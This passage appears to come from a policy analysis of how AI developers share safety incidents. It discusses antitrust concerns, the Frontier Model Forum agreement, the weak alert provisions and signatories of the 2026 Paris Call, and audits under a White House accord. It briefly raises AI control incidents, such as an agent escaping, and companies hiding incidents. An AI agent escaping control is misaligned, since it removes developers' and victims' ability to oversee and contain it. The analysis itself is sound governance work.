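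Antitrust law is a fairly weak reason for companies to withhold technical information, though they sometimes cite it because regulators are suspicious of agreements between competitors. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' lawyers on the scope of its agreement and the legal protections. An agreement to delay a release or abandon a kind of test after an incident would be riskier, since it could limit what customers are able to buy. Clearer legal protection would remove an obstacle to such agreements, but it wouldn't give a company a reason to reveal an incident it would rather hide.

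### The alerts promised in Paris

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They called rapid alert systems essential, and the alerts could pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments.

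The Paris Call includes some of what the Forum's agreement lacks. It explicitly mentions "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm, so an agent's escape would clearly be covered. Hugging Face signed it, which puts a victim of such an incident in the same arrangement as the developer responsible. The governments also promised secure and confidential channels for employees and others who raise concerns about systemic risks, which could make withheld incidents more likely to be exposed.

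The wording on alerts is much weaker than the heading suggests. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about them. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it should cover. The text sets no deadline for sending an alert, names no recipient and contains no penalty for failing to send one. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks means of enforcement.

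The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government's version from the next day lists nine of each. The declaration was still open to new signatures, which explains the additional governments but not why the Japanese company Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian list. The United States and China did not sign. Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Amazon, Google or Meta, so only half of the Forum's members had signed.

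A company that doesn't sign may still receive some of the benefit, because an alert about a flaw in widely used test software would soon reach everybody. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn described this kind of free riding. Companies can also have other reasons for not signing, such as objections to the passages on outside evaluation or legal responsibility, so the lack of signatures from Google and Meta doesn't show that they intend to withhold incidents.

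Both companies did sign the White House accord in September, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia. Fischer and Presta note that the accord commits them to audits as well as controls. An auditor who can read a company's transcripts may find an incident that the company has overlooked or would rather not mention, whereas under the Paris Call the company decides whether to send an alert.
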